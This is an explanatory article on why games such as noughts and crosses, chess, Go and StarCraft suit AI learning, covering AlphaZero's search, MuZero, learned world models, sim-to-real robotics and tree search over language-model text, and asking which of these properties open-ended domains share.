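# Why games suit AI, and whether open-ended domains share the same properties

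## What a game gives a learning machine

AI researchers have used games as test problems since the 1950s, and computers now play many of the best-known games better than any person. Five systems are often cited as examples. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997, examining up to 200 million positions a second, according to *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs (Plaat, 2026). AlphaGo, from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the East Asian board game Go, four games to one in March 2016. Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker in January 2017. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone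 and became superhuman at all three. AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, reached Grandmaster, the top league of the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, in 2019.

Whether similar methods can do as well in science, business or politics depends a good deal on what a game gives a program before it starts learning. Even a very small game shows what that is.

### Noughts and crosses, as a program meets it

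To play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a program needs a record of what each square holds (a cross, a nought or nothing) and whose turn it is. It needs a list of legal moves, which are the empty squares, and a rule that each move puts the player's mark on the chosen square, passes the turn and changes nothing else. It also needs a test for the end of the game (three in a row or a full board) and a result, which is a win, a loss or a draw.

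A programmer can write all of this in a page of code. The part that takes a situation and a move and returns the next situation is a simulator, and this one is perfect because it never differs from the game two people play on paper. The game is also tiny. Each of the nine squares can be in one of three states, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements of the board, and players can fill the squares in at most 9! = 362,880 orders.

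The program receives the result as a number called the reward, which is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Every move before the last one earns 0. Because one player's win is the other's loss, their rewards always add up to zero, which makes this a zero-sum game.

The rule by which a program chooses its move in a given situation is its policy. For noughts and crosses the policy can be a plain table with one entry per position. A value function is an estimate of the final result to expect from a position, so a position that nearly always leads to a win has a value close to +1. One way to find good moves and exact values is tree search, which means trying out sequences of moves in the simulator before choosing one. Take this position, with X to move and the digits marking empty squares:

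```
X | O | O
4 | X | 6
7 | X | O
```

O threatens to complete the right-hand column on square 6. If X plays 4, X loses, for a value of −1. The move creates threats on both 6 and 7, which would win in many positions, but O moves next and completes the column. Playing 7 loses in the same way. If X plays 6, X blocks the column and threatens the middle row, so O has to take 4. X then fills the last square, and the game is a draw with value 0. A search over the six possible continuations therefore picks square 6. This procedure, called minimax, assumes that X always takes the highest value available and O the lowest.

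That assumption has a drawback. *Tic-Tac-Toe*, a web demonstration of a textbook example by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, points out that minimax plays the same way against everyone, so it cannot exploit a weak opponent's mistakes. In the position above, minimax rates squares 4 and 7 alike, at −1, but 4 is better against an opponent who picks squares at random. If X plays 4, O wins half the time by taking 6 and otherwise loses, so X averages 0. If X plays 7, O either wins or draws, and X averages −½. Square 6 is still X's best move, with an average of +½.

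A program can pick up such differences from experience. In the method that the demonstration uses, temporal-difference learning, the program keeps a value V for each position and adjusts it after each move:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the earlier position, s′ is the later one, and α is a small number such as 0.1. If a position's value starts at 0 and the next move wins the game, so that V(s′) = 1, the stored value rises to 0.1. A second win through the same position raises it to 0.19, and the value of the position before it also begins to rise. Over many games, these updates carry the single number at the end of the game back to the moves that led there. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which actions that led to higher reward become more likely.

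Many games require an opponent. In self-play, the program plays copies of itself, so it always has an opponent that improves as it does.

### The same form at the size of Go

Programs receive larger games in the same form. *Pgx* (2023), a library of fast game simulators for reinforcement learning, includes a typical version of Go. The program sees the 19-by-19 board as 17 grids. Sixteen show where each side's stones stood over the last eight steps, and one shows whose turn it is. The program chooses among 362 actions, one for each point on the board and one for passing. At the end of the game it receives a reward of +1, −1 or 0. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of learning with several players, classes Go as a two-player zero-sum game with no element of chance and a reward only at the end.

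A chess position typically offers about 35 moves and a Go position about 250, and Plaat estimates that there are 10⁴⁷ possible positions in chess and 10¹⁷⁰ in Go. Looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and about 3.9 billion in Go. No table can hold the value of every position, and no exhaustive search can reach the end of the game from the opening. Programs can use neural networks instead. A policy network narrows the search by proposing a few plausible moves, and a value network estimates the result from positions in the middle of the game, so the search can stop there.

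The policy network of the original AlphaGo first learned from 30 million positions in games between people on an internet Go server, and then from self-play. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, started from the rules and studied no human games, as Quanta Magazine (2018) reported.

### Six properties that help

Writers on the subject credit the success of these programs to a handful of properties, most of which the small example already has.

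Exact rules make a perfect simulator possible. Even in Go, the rules people use are not always exact. There are several rule sets, and the Japanese one relies in part on the two players agreeing which stones are dead. Computer Go commonly uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a machine can apply without any such agreement. Rules can also be exact when a game involves chance. In backgammon, dice decide how far the pieces move, and a simulator can reproduce their odds exactly.

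Because the legal moves form a list, a program can score every option and compare the scores. Poker fits this description less well because a bet can be almost any size, and Plaat calls its set of actions practically continuous.

Each trial takes little time or effort because a practice game is only a computation, and losing one harms nobody. Games offer good or even perfect simulators and therefore unlimited data, according to Li's survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod had something like this in mind in 1965 when he called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists favour because it breeds so fast.

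A game's clear result is the reward during training. Afterwards, two programs can play each other to determine which is better, and rating systems such as Elo turn many such results into ratings on a single scale.

In chess and Go, both players see everything that matters, which game theorists call perfect information. Card games lack it, and so do games with simultaneous moves, because each player must choose without knowing the other's move. *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* (2020), a survey of AI in games, classifies games separately by how much the players can see and by whether chance is involved. Backgammon combines full visibility with chance.

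The last property is that the rules stay fixed, which is easy to overlook because nobody has to do anything to make it so. A program that trains for weeks under one set of rules plays its match under the same set, and no move by either player can change them.

### Two lists, drawn up for different purposes

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, gave the best-known short list of conditions for a problem that suits AI in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024). The problem should have a massive combinatorial search space, meaning that the possible solutions are combinations of many choices and too numerous to check one by one. It should have a clear objective function, a number to push up or down. And there should be plenty of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

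The condition that the search space be large makes most sense as a test of whether learning is worth the trouble. Noughts and crosses fails it because a computer can check every possibility without a neural network. Size is what makes Go hard, and size alone would not help a network learn. In a lecture at Cambridge in March 2025, also called *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI*, Hassabis described structure in the space that a network can learn and then use to guide the search.

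His wording on data and simulators has shifted a little. On the Nobel slide, either one is sufficient. In a later interview, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), he said that a problem would ideally have both, and he allowed for a "learnable" simulator where none exists. A simulator learned from experience is usually called a world model. His laboratory's AlphaZero had a perfect simulator and no human games. AlphaFold, the laboratory's program for predicting protein shapes, which earned him the prize, learned from a public archive of about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over decades of experiments.

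Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, published the other list in a May 2017 blog post, "AlphaGo, in context", just after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. According to Li, the list has seven items: Go is fully deterministic; it is fully observable; its actions are discrete, so a program can enumerate them; a perfect simulator is available; games are relatively short; evaluation is clear and fast, which allows a great many trials; and there are huge collections of games between human players.

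Karpathy used his list to show how narrow AlphaGo's achievement was, while Hassabis uses his to choose what to work on next. Karpathy's list is longer partly because it covers all the properties Go has, and Hassabis's includes only those a problem must have.

| Property | Hassabis, 2024 | Karpathy, 2017, as reported by Li |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Accurate simulator, or data in its place | Perfect simulator; no element of chance |
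| Listed moves | Implied by "combinatorial" | Discrete actions |
| Cheap trials | Efficient simulator, or data in its place | Short games, fast evaluation |
| Clear result | Clear objective function | Clear evaluation |
| Full visibility | Not listed | Fully observable |
| Rules that stay fixed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Human examples | One source of data | Huge collections of human games |
| Very many possibilities | Required | Not listed |

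The most important difference between the lists is how they treat data. Karpathy counted human games as an advantage in addition to the simulator. Five months later AlphaGo Zero learned without them, so Li drops them from the list. Hassabis, at least in the 2024 version, treats data and simulators as substitutes, which allows for problems that nobody can simulate but that have good records. On Karpathy's list, such a problem would lack the perfect simulator and probably also the ability to run many trials easily.

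Neither list includes fixed rules, perhaps because a perfect simulator seems to imply them. But a simulator stays perfect only as long as the domain it models doesn't change. Both lists also omit an opponent, although self-play depends on having one.

### Open-ended domains

An open-ended domain is an area of activity in which the rules, the available actions or the goal are not fully given in advance. Plaat gives the examples of preparing a meal, performing a dance and falling in love, where the goals and rules are often implicit. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make a similar distinction based on reward alone. They describe closed problems as having a single, precisely defined reward and open-ended ones as having many rewards that seem ill-defined. Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton write that the game-playing systems did not make the move from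 closed problems to open-ended ones.

The wider definition is more useful for comparing domains, because a domain can have some of the properties and lack others. This is true even among games. Poker has exact rules and a clear result, but players cannot see each other's cards. In StarCraft, players also move simultaneously, and each sees only part of the map. Outside games the combinations are more varied. A drug trial can have a clear result and obey laws of nature that never change, yet take years for a single attempt. A company can measure its profit exactly while its competitors and government keep changing the conditions under which it operates. Li notes that in health care, robotics and driving, it is usually hard to collect enough data and hard or impossible to build a realistic simulator. These are separate obstacles. A robot maker with a mediocre simulator may still be able to gather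 more data by running more robots, whereas a hospital cannot try a thousand treatments on one patient. The label "open-ended" therefore reveals little about how well a machine can learn in a domain, and each domain has to be examined property by property.

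## Known rules and perfect simulators

The rules of chess determine the position that results from each move. A program that contains these rules can look ahead as far as its computing time allows and compute every position correctly, though it may misjudge which side has the advantage.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero complete knowledge of the rules. Its search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal replies, recognise the end of a game and score it.

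Making a game's rules exact can mean changing the game slightly. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules of Go, stones that two people would agree are dead still count for their owner until the opponent captures them. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Eric Jang*, the robotics researcher Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo, explains that programs therefore have to play every game out, which can take about 300 moves.

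### How AlphaZero searches

The program builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. For each branch it stores how many times the search has followed it, the average value of the positions reached through it, and the probability the policy network assigned to the move. In training it runs 800 simulations before each move, each with four steps: select, expand, evaluate and back up.

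To select, the program starts at the root and follows the move with the highest score, then does the same in the next position, until it reaches a move it has not tried before. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, print the scoring rule for AlphaZero's successor MuZero, which uses AlphaZero's constants in board games:

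```
score(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c(s) × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

c(s) = 1.25 + ln[ (N(s) + 19,652 + 1) / 19,652 ]
```

Here s is a position and a is a move from it. Q(s,a) is the average value found so far after that move, on a scale from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). P(s,a) is the policy network's probability for the move. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have taken the move, and N(s) is the sum of those counts over all moves from s. c(s) sets the weight given to exploration, and it rises slowly, from 1.25 to 1.29 over 800 simulations.

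The second part of the score is large for a move that the network favours and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks with every visit. Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position with three moves, so that √N(s) = 10 and c(s) = 1.255:

| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.62 | 0.093 | 0.713 |
| B | 0.30 | 16 | 0.48 | 0.221 | 0.701 |
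| C | 0.10 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.251 | **0.751** |

The program selects C, although A has the better average, because four visits are too little evidence to rely on. To expand the tree, it gets the position after the new move from the simulator and adds it. To evaluate that position, it passes it to the neural network, which returns probabilities for the next moves and an estimate v of the result. If the game is over, the program uses the actual result instead of v.

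To back up, the program returns along the path to the root, adding one to each count N and including v in each average Q, so Q becomes (N × Q + v) / (N + 1). Since one side's gain is the other's loss, v is replaced by 1 − v on alternate moves. If v is 0.30 from the point of view of the player choosing C, the average for C falls from 0.50 to 0.46 and its score falls to 0.670, and the next simulation goes to A.

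In a match, AlphaZero plays the move its search visited most. In training, it picks moves in proportion to their visits, and adjusts the policy network to predict those proportions and the value network to predict the final result. The simulator therefore improves the current move and, through training, the network's initial estimates in later games.

The network's estimates contain errors, and Silver and colleagues think that averaging helps to cancel them. Minimax instead passes the largest error in a part of the tree up to the root. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for the leading program Stockfish, yet it lost none of their 100 games. But averaging helps only if the estimates are of positions that can arise, which the exact rules guarantee.

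### Planning with a model that is slightly wrong

If a model mispredicts the next situation with probability e at each step, and errors at different steps are independent, it simulates a plan of H steps correctly with probability (1 − e)^H. With an error rate of 1%, that probability is 90% for 10 steps, 61% for 50 steps and 13% for 200. To simulate a 200-step plan correctly 90% of the time, the model must make no more than about one error in 1,900 steps.

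In physical systems, predicted positions and speeds are usually slightly off, and these errors can grow or shrink over later steps. Li gives a rough bound on the error after H steps of ε × L^H / (L − 1), where ε is the largest error in one step and L measures how much the system can stretch a small difference in one step. If L is 1.1, the bound is about 26 times the one-step error after 10 steps and nearly 1,200 times after 50. If L is below 1, old errors fade. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022), which covers both simulated and real machines, found that large errors were most closely associated with instability in the machine itself.

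These calculations leave out the effect of choosing. A planner compares many candidate plans and keeps the one with the best predicted result, and a plan can look best because it is good or because the model overrates it. If the model badly overrates one plan in a hundred, there is a 95% chance that 300 candidates include at least one such plan, and the planner will choose it if its predicted result beats the others. The model's errors are then much more common in chosen plans than in average ones.

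Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this with published world models. In one test task, called Wall, an agent must get through a door between two rooms. The planner draws 300 random sequences of actions, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will bring the agent closest to the goal, draws 300 more like those, and repeats this 30 times. Its plan succeeded on 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30, and 28% when the search was extended to 60 rounds. The predicted distance from the goal kept falling, so the planner was replacing plans that worked with plans that the model wrongly rated as better.

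In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the loss was at most 8%, and in two of those it was zero. The predicted cost was nearly useless for detecting failing plans; on Wall, it did about as well as a coin toss. Adding a small second network that infers the actions from the predicted situations helped, because the planner could then penalise plans in which the inferred actions differ from the planned ones. This raised success on Wall to 76%.

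Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal the problem either. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), where the learned part was the reward, one scorer was 88% accurate on held-out test data, but its ranking of the planner's own proposals correlated at only 0.07 with the true reward.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a general proof that such errors exist. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from their true ranking. On a large enough set of policies, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it preserves the entire ranking or gives all policies the same value. However, the theorem doesn't establish that a planner will find the misranked pair or that the mistake will do much harm.

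The formula (1 − e)^H can also overstate the effect of errors, because it treats every error as fatal when many don't affect the choice of action. A model that gets the colour of a wall wrong can still guide a robot to the door. Also, few planners carry out a long plan without checking the results. Many execute the first action or two, observe the real situation and plan again, which engineers call model predictive control. Each prediction then starts from a fresh observation and only has to be good enough to choose the next action.

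Replanning often reduces the effect of prediction errors, but it doesn't eliminate it. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging a two-jointed pendulum upright, and suggests that short predictions and constant replanning are the reason. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, Tian and colleagues report 64% success without replanning, 70% with it, and 81% with both replanning and their check. Replanning also comes too late if the first action breaks something.

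### MuZero, which learned the model it searched with

MuZero searches much as AlphaZero does, but it doesn't use the game's rules inside the search tree. It has three learned parts. The first turns the board, or the recent frames of a video game, into a set of numbers called the hidden state. The second, which replaces the simulator, takes a hidden state and a move and returns the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third returns move probabilities and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

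The hidden state does not have to contain the whole board. During training, the program starts from a recorded position, applies the next five moves that were played, and compares its predictions with the results of search and play. It adjusts all three parts to predict the reward, the value and the choice of move. Training does not penalize mistakes about the board that don't affect these predictions.

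Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also beat the previous best program on 42 of 57 Atari video games. More surprisingly, given the trouble planners have with learned models, MuZero kept up with AlphaZero's perfect simulator in Go even at ten seconds of search per move, though it had trained with about a tenth of a second. In Atari, the gains from more search levelled off at about 100 simulations, which the team attributed to a less accurate model.

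MuZero still relied on the rules, because it practised in the real game, where an exact program applied them. After every move MuZero played, that program returned the true position, listed the legal moves, and reported the result if the game was over. The program did not check the moves MuZero imagined in its search, so the search could include illegal moves or continue past the end of the game. MuZero learned from practice to give illegal moves a low probability and to hold its value estimate steady after the game ended.

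The MuZero team presents the method as a possible route to real-world problems that have no perfect simulator. That seems right where real experience is plentiful, but where it is scarce, the method lacks the supply of correct examples it needs to learn a model. MuZero learned its model from millions of games.

### World models trained on recorded play

Minecraft, a video game in which players dig and build in a randomly generated landscape, has become a common test for world models. Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 3, the system in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first to find diamonds from scratch without human examples. Every trained copy found one within 100 million steps of play. Like MuZero, Dreamer 3 learned its model while playing the real game.

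Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, which included the players' actions. It first learned to predict the next video frames, then learned to imitate the players, and finally improved by reinforcement learning inside its own model. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it made a stone pickaxe over 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. No earlier system had found diamonds after learning from recordings alone.

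Each imagined run was short and started from a recorded moment. When it stopped, a value function estimated the rewards still to come, so the model didn't have to simulate 20 minutes correctly. Li lists short runs like these among the standard defences against accumulating error.

Hafner and colleagues also had a person attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside several Minecraft models. The player could complete 14 in Dreamer 4's model and five in Oasis, the best earlier model they tested. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures that the player had not built. Dreamer 4's model works from only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change.

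Given the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model still achieved 85% of the improvement that a full set of actions brings, on one measure of image accuracy. This result bears on subjects well outside games, because video of the world is plentiful but records of exactly what someone did to cause each change are rare.

Google DeepMind's Genie models cover a far wider range of scenes, but less precisely. The company announced the latest, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*) and opened it to subscribers three weeks later (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). A user describes a place or supplies an image, walks through the result in real time, and can change the weather or add objects by typing.

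*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges objects and details can drift in longer sessions. Viewers of the launch footage noticed a castle tower change from square to round and a motorcyclist gain a helmet. These are isolated observations, and Google's launch examples came with no physics benchmark to show how often such changes happen. A conventional game engine avoids them by storing the state of the world. If a player locks a door and walks away, the engine keeps a record that the door is locked.

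Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine why physical accuracy lags behind appearance in generated video in *Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine*. A game engine can check with little computation whether two objects overlap or whether a path is open. No comparable check exists for generated video, and measuring depth, motion and contact in the real world is expensive. They propose training on the records that game developers produce as they build and test scenes. This would give a model many correct examples of how engines treat objects, though an engine's physics is simplified.

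### From simulated robots to real ones

Robot makers can build simulators from known equations of motion, which Genie lacks. But they have trouble getting details right, such as how much a rubber fingertip grips, how late a motor responds, or how a cable drags. A policy trained in simulation can learn to depend on a wrong value for any of these and then fail on the real robot.

One remedy, called domain randomization, is to train in many slightly different simulators, with friction, weights, delays and lighting drawn at random. A trick that works only because one value is wrong then fails in most of them. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues used this method to train a vision system on crude simulated images with random textures, and the system located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

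OpenAI took the method further in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). A conventional algorithm chose which faces to turn, and a controller trained entirely in simulation carried out the turns. On the real hand, it succeeded in 60% of attempts at scrambles that needed 15 turns and 20% of attempts at the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. Dropping the cube once ended an attempt, so in longer solutions the simulator's inaccuracies had more chances to cause a failure.

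Another remedy is to correct the simulator with measurements. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Elia Kaufmann and colleagues recorded a drone's real flights, learned how they differed from simulated ones, and added the differences to the simulator before further training. The drone, Swift, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It flew a known course, and each lap took well under a minute, so a small set of measurements could cover most of the conditions it would face.

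### Which real systems have good simulators

Digital circuits come closest to games, because engineers build them to follow rules. A transistor's voltage can vary continuously, but a good design keeps it within two separate ranges, so engineers can treat each signal as a 0 or a 1 and simulate the logic exactly. They test processors this way before paying a factory to make any. This simulation doesn't cover overheating or manufacturing faults, so engineers need other, less exact models for those.

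In physics, a good simulator needs known laws, a measurable starting state, and errors that grow slowly. The planets meet these conditions well enough for space agencies to plan a probe's route years ahead. For weather, forecasters know the main equations but cannot measure the whole atmosphere. Faster computers help only up to a point, because small errors in today's readings grow until detailed forecasts lose their value after about two weeks.

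A living cell obeys the same physics, but that helps little in practice. A cell contains thousands of kinds of interacting molecules, biologists have never measured most of the reaction rates, and many of their methods for measuring a cell's contents destroy it. Simulating a cell atom by atom for even a minute is far beyond any computer. AlphaFold avoided the need for simulation on one narrow problem, predicting the shapes of proteins, by learning from shapes that had already been measured.

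There are no comparably precise laws for firms and electorates. A company's spreadsheet adds up its costs correctly, but its forecast depends on someone's guess about how many customers will leave after a price rise. Much of the information needed to predict this is in customers' heads or a competitor's files. Pollsters have the same difficulty with voters. They can question a few thousand people, but they can test their model against a national election only every few years, and under different circumstances each time.

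## A fixed list of legal moves

A simulator can return the next situation only after a program gives it an action to try. In a board game, the rules also supply a complete list of legal actions, so the best move is certain to be on it.

### How a program uses the list

AlphaZero's policy network has a fixed set of outputs, one for each move that could be legal. For chess, Silver and colleagues counted 73 ways for a piece to leave a square: 56 combinations of direction and distance, eight knight's moves, and nine ways for a pawn to promote to a piece other than a queen. Multiplying by the 64 squares gives 4,672 outputs. Shogi has 11,259 outputs and Go has 362.

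In a typical chess position, only about 35 of the 4,672 moves are legal. The program sets the probabilities of the illegal moves to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. If the network gives 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 to three legal moves and spreads the other 0.50 over illegal ones, the three legal moves end up with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, as in the worked example of AlphaZero's search above.

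AlphaZero's search delays moves with low probabilities but doesn't rule them out, although it may finish its 800 simulations before trying them. In training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the move probabilities for the current position, so it sometimes explores a move the network has underrated.

### How fast the possibilities multiply

A program that looks d turns ahead, with b options at each turn, faces b^d sequences of moves. Silver, Nham and colleagues (2016), who introduced AlphaGo, give round figures for chess and Go. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, gives one for StarCraft II, the game AlphaStar played.

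| Game | Options per turn | Turns | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 35 | 80 | 3 × 10¹²³ |
| Go | 250 | 150 | 5 × 10³⁵⁹ |
| StarCraft II | 10²⁶ | 1,000 (a full game has thousands) | 10²⁶'⁰⁰⁰ |

Ten moves of Go with 250 options each allow about 9.5 × 10²³ sequences. At 80,000 a second, the rate at which AlphaZero examined chess positions, a computer would need about 380 billion years to examine them all. If the policy narrows each choice to five plausible moves, there are only 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences, which the same computer could examine in about two minutes.

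The saving depends on the policy keeping the moves that matter. If its five moves include the one that matters 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will keep the right move all ten times only about 60% of the time. This is a good reason for AlphaZero to search unpromising moves less instead of excluding them.

### AlphaStar's 10²⁶ options

A single decision in StarCraft has about a hundred times as many options as there are ten-move sequences in Go. A large share of these options comes from choosing which units to command. A player can give an order to any subset of their units, and an army of 50 has 2⁵⁰ subsets, or about 10¹⁵. The player could send each subset to any of the 65,536 points into which AlphaStar divides the map, so no network could have a separate output for every combination.

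AlphaStar answers a series of smaller questions instead: which of several hundred types of action to take, which units should carry it out, what the target is, whether to queue the order behind earlier ones, whether to repeat it, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. It draws each answer from a distribution that depends on the answers so far, and the probability of the whole action is the product:

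P(action) = P(part 1) × P(part 2 | part 1) × P(part 3 | parts 1 and 2) × …

The numbers of options are now added rather than multiplied. For the army of 50, a network that picks units one at a time needs roughly 70,000 scores instead of nearly 10²⁰. The drawback is that AlphaStar can sample a good action but cannot rank every possible action. It also plays directly from its policy without searching ahead, which, as Vinyals and colleagues note, avoids the problems that search has with imperfect models.

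Even with every action available, good strategies were hard to find. A program that has learned to fight with ground units gets worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. It is very unlikely to discover, through random trials, the thousands of correct steps that would make aircraft worth building. People had already done much of this exploring, so AlphaStar began by imitating players in 971,000 recorded games, and its later training penalized it for straying from their style. In a simplified test, a version without any human data reached a rating of 149, against 1,540 for the version that made full use of it.

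### Actions that nobody has listed

Outside games, people often act without a fixed list of options. Someone answering a complaint can write any sentence. A chemist can list the substances in the storeroom, but an experiment also needs temperatures, timings and a way of measuring the result. The chemist may even have to invent an instrument. Two companies negotiating a contract can add any clause that both will sign.

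Where there is no fixed list of legal moves, a language model can instead choose from a fixed list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The list usually has tens of thousands of tokens or more. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token, the program draws one and appends it, and the network runs again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. AlphaStar's formula has the same form, and Vinyals and colleagues make this comparison. A language model can therefore give some probability to any letter, experimental plan or contract that words can express, including those nobody has written.

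The tree this produces is much less convenient than a game's. A StarCraft action is complete after six parts, but a text can run to thousands of tokens, and no rule makes useless continuations illegal. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, the length of one sentence. A policy that narrows each choice to five plausible tokens still leaves about 10¹⁴ strings, ten million times the number of sequences left by considering five options per move over ten moves of Go.

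Many branches in a search over text differ only in wording. When two orders of play lead to the same Go position, a program can store them as one. But two sentences that make the same point look like separate moves, so the program may explore both.

### Tree search over text

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to adapt AlphaGo's method while developing R1, a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The team prompted the model to mark off its reasoning steps with tags, so that a search could treat each step as a move. A value model trained beforehand guided the search towards answers. The team then trained both the policy and the value model on the questions and the answers the search found, and repeated the process.

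The number of possible continuations was far too large, so the team limited how many the search could add at each point. The search then tended to get stuck on lines of reasoning that were better than nearby alternatives but still not good enough. The value model was also a weakness, because its scores for unfinished reasoning guided every step and the team found it hard to train well enough to get the round-by-round improvement that AlphaGo's progress had depended on.

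DeepSeek did find that search can help when a model answers, if a value model has been trained in advance, and it warned that its own failure does not prove the approach cannot work. For R1, it had the model write whole solutions and rewarded the correct ones. The model learned to check its steps, back up and try another approach within a single text, without an external search tree. It solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition on the first attempt, and 86.7% when the team took the most common of several answers.

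Eric Jang gave a more specific explanation in a May 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. AlphaZero's scoring rule counts how often the search has tried each move. A language model almost never proposes the same next step twice, so the counts stay at zero or one and each average is based on at most one result. Jang also suspects that the rule favours steps that look obviously right but lead nowhere. He expects search to work better in mathematics, where one can back up and compare paths, than in a business negotiation, and he doesn't rule out that search could return in some other form.

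One way to make the counts meaningful is to draw a limited number of candidate sentences at each point and let the search revisit only those. This gives the program a list of moves again, but the list is only a sample of the possible ones. If a useful step has a 2% chance of appearing in each draw, 24 draws will miss it 62% of the time, and searching longer among those 24 candidates won't find it.

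Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, tested such a search with Llama 2, a small model from 2023. Using AlphaZero's rule, the model solved 56.7% of school-level word problems with a medium search and 53.6% with a larger one. The larger search had spent its extra simulations on a few favoured candidates. The team replaced the rule with a knockout. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, each candidate gets one simulation, the best four get two more each, and the best two get four more each. With the knockout, accuracy rose as the search grew, reaching 58.4% with the larger search.

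Their other task was a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The knockout search scored 85.3%, while writing 32 complete answers and keeping the one the value model rated highest scored 54.1%. On the word problems, the gap was much smaller, 58.4% against 53.4%. The larger gap on the puzzle probably has a lot to do with its moves. The puzzle is like a small board game, with at most 36 ways to combine two of the four numbers and at most 3,888 ways to play it to the end.

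Later successes have mostly restored something the board games had. The clearest cases use Lean, a programming language for proofs, whose checker rejects an invalid step at once and returns what is left to prove. The checker serves as both the list of legal moves and the simulator. DeepSeek itself had combined tree search with Lean's feedback in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2025). DeepMind's AlphaProof also searches over proof steps in Lean (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*). For ordinary text, *Incentivizing LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Functional Monte Carlo Tree Search* adds special tokens to the model's vocabulary for operations such as analysing, verifying and refining. A search can choose among these tokens much as it chooses among moves, although what the model writes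 after each one is as open as before.

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained MuZero-like programs on board games. They recorded which moves the search preferred and what would have followed, checked each record by replaying it, and turned the records into written reasoning. After a small language model was trained on these texts alone, its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, and its win rate in games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%. The language model did no tree search when it answered. The size of the gain varied with the model, but the result suggests that some of what a search finds among a fixed list of moves is also useful in domains without such a list.

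### Choosing an option and inventing one

Suppose a buyer offers £9 million for a company and the owner wants £11 million. A program with a list of prices can look for the one most likely to close the deal. A good lawyer might propose £9 million now and up to £2 million later if sales grow. The program could not find that offer, however deeply it searched, because its list contains only prices.

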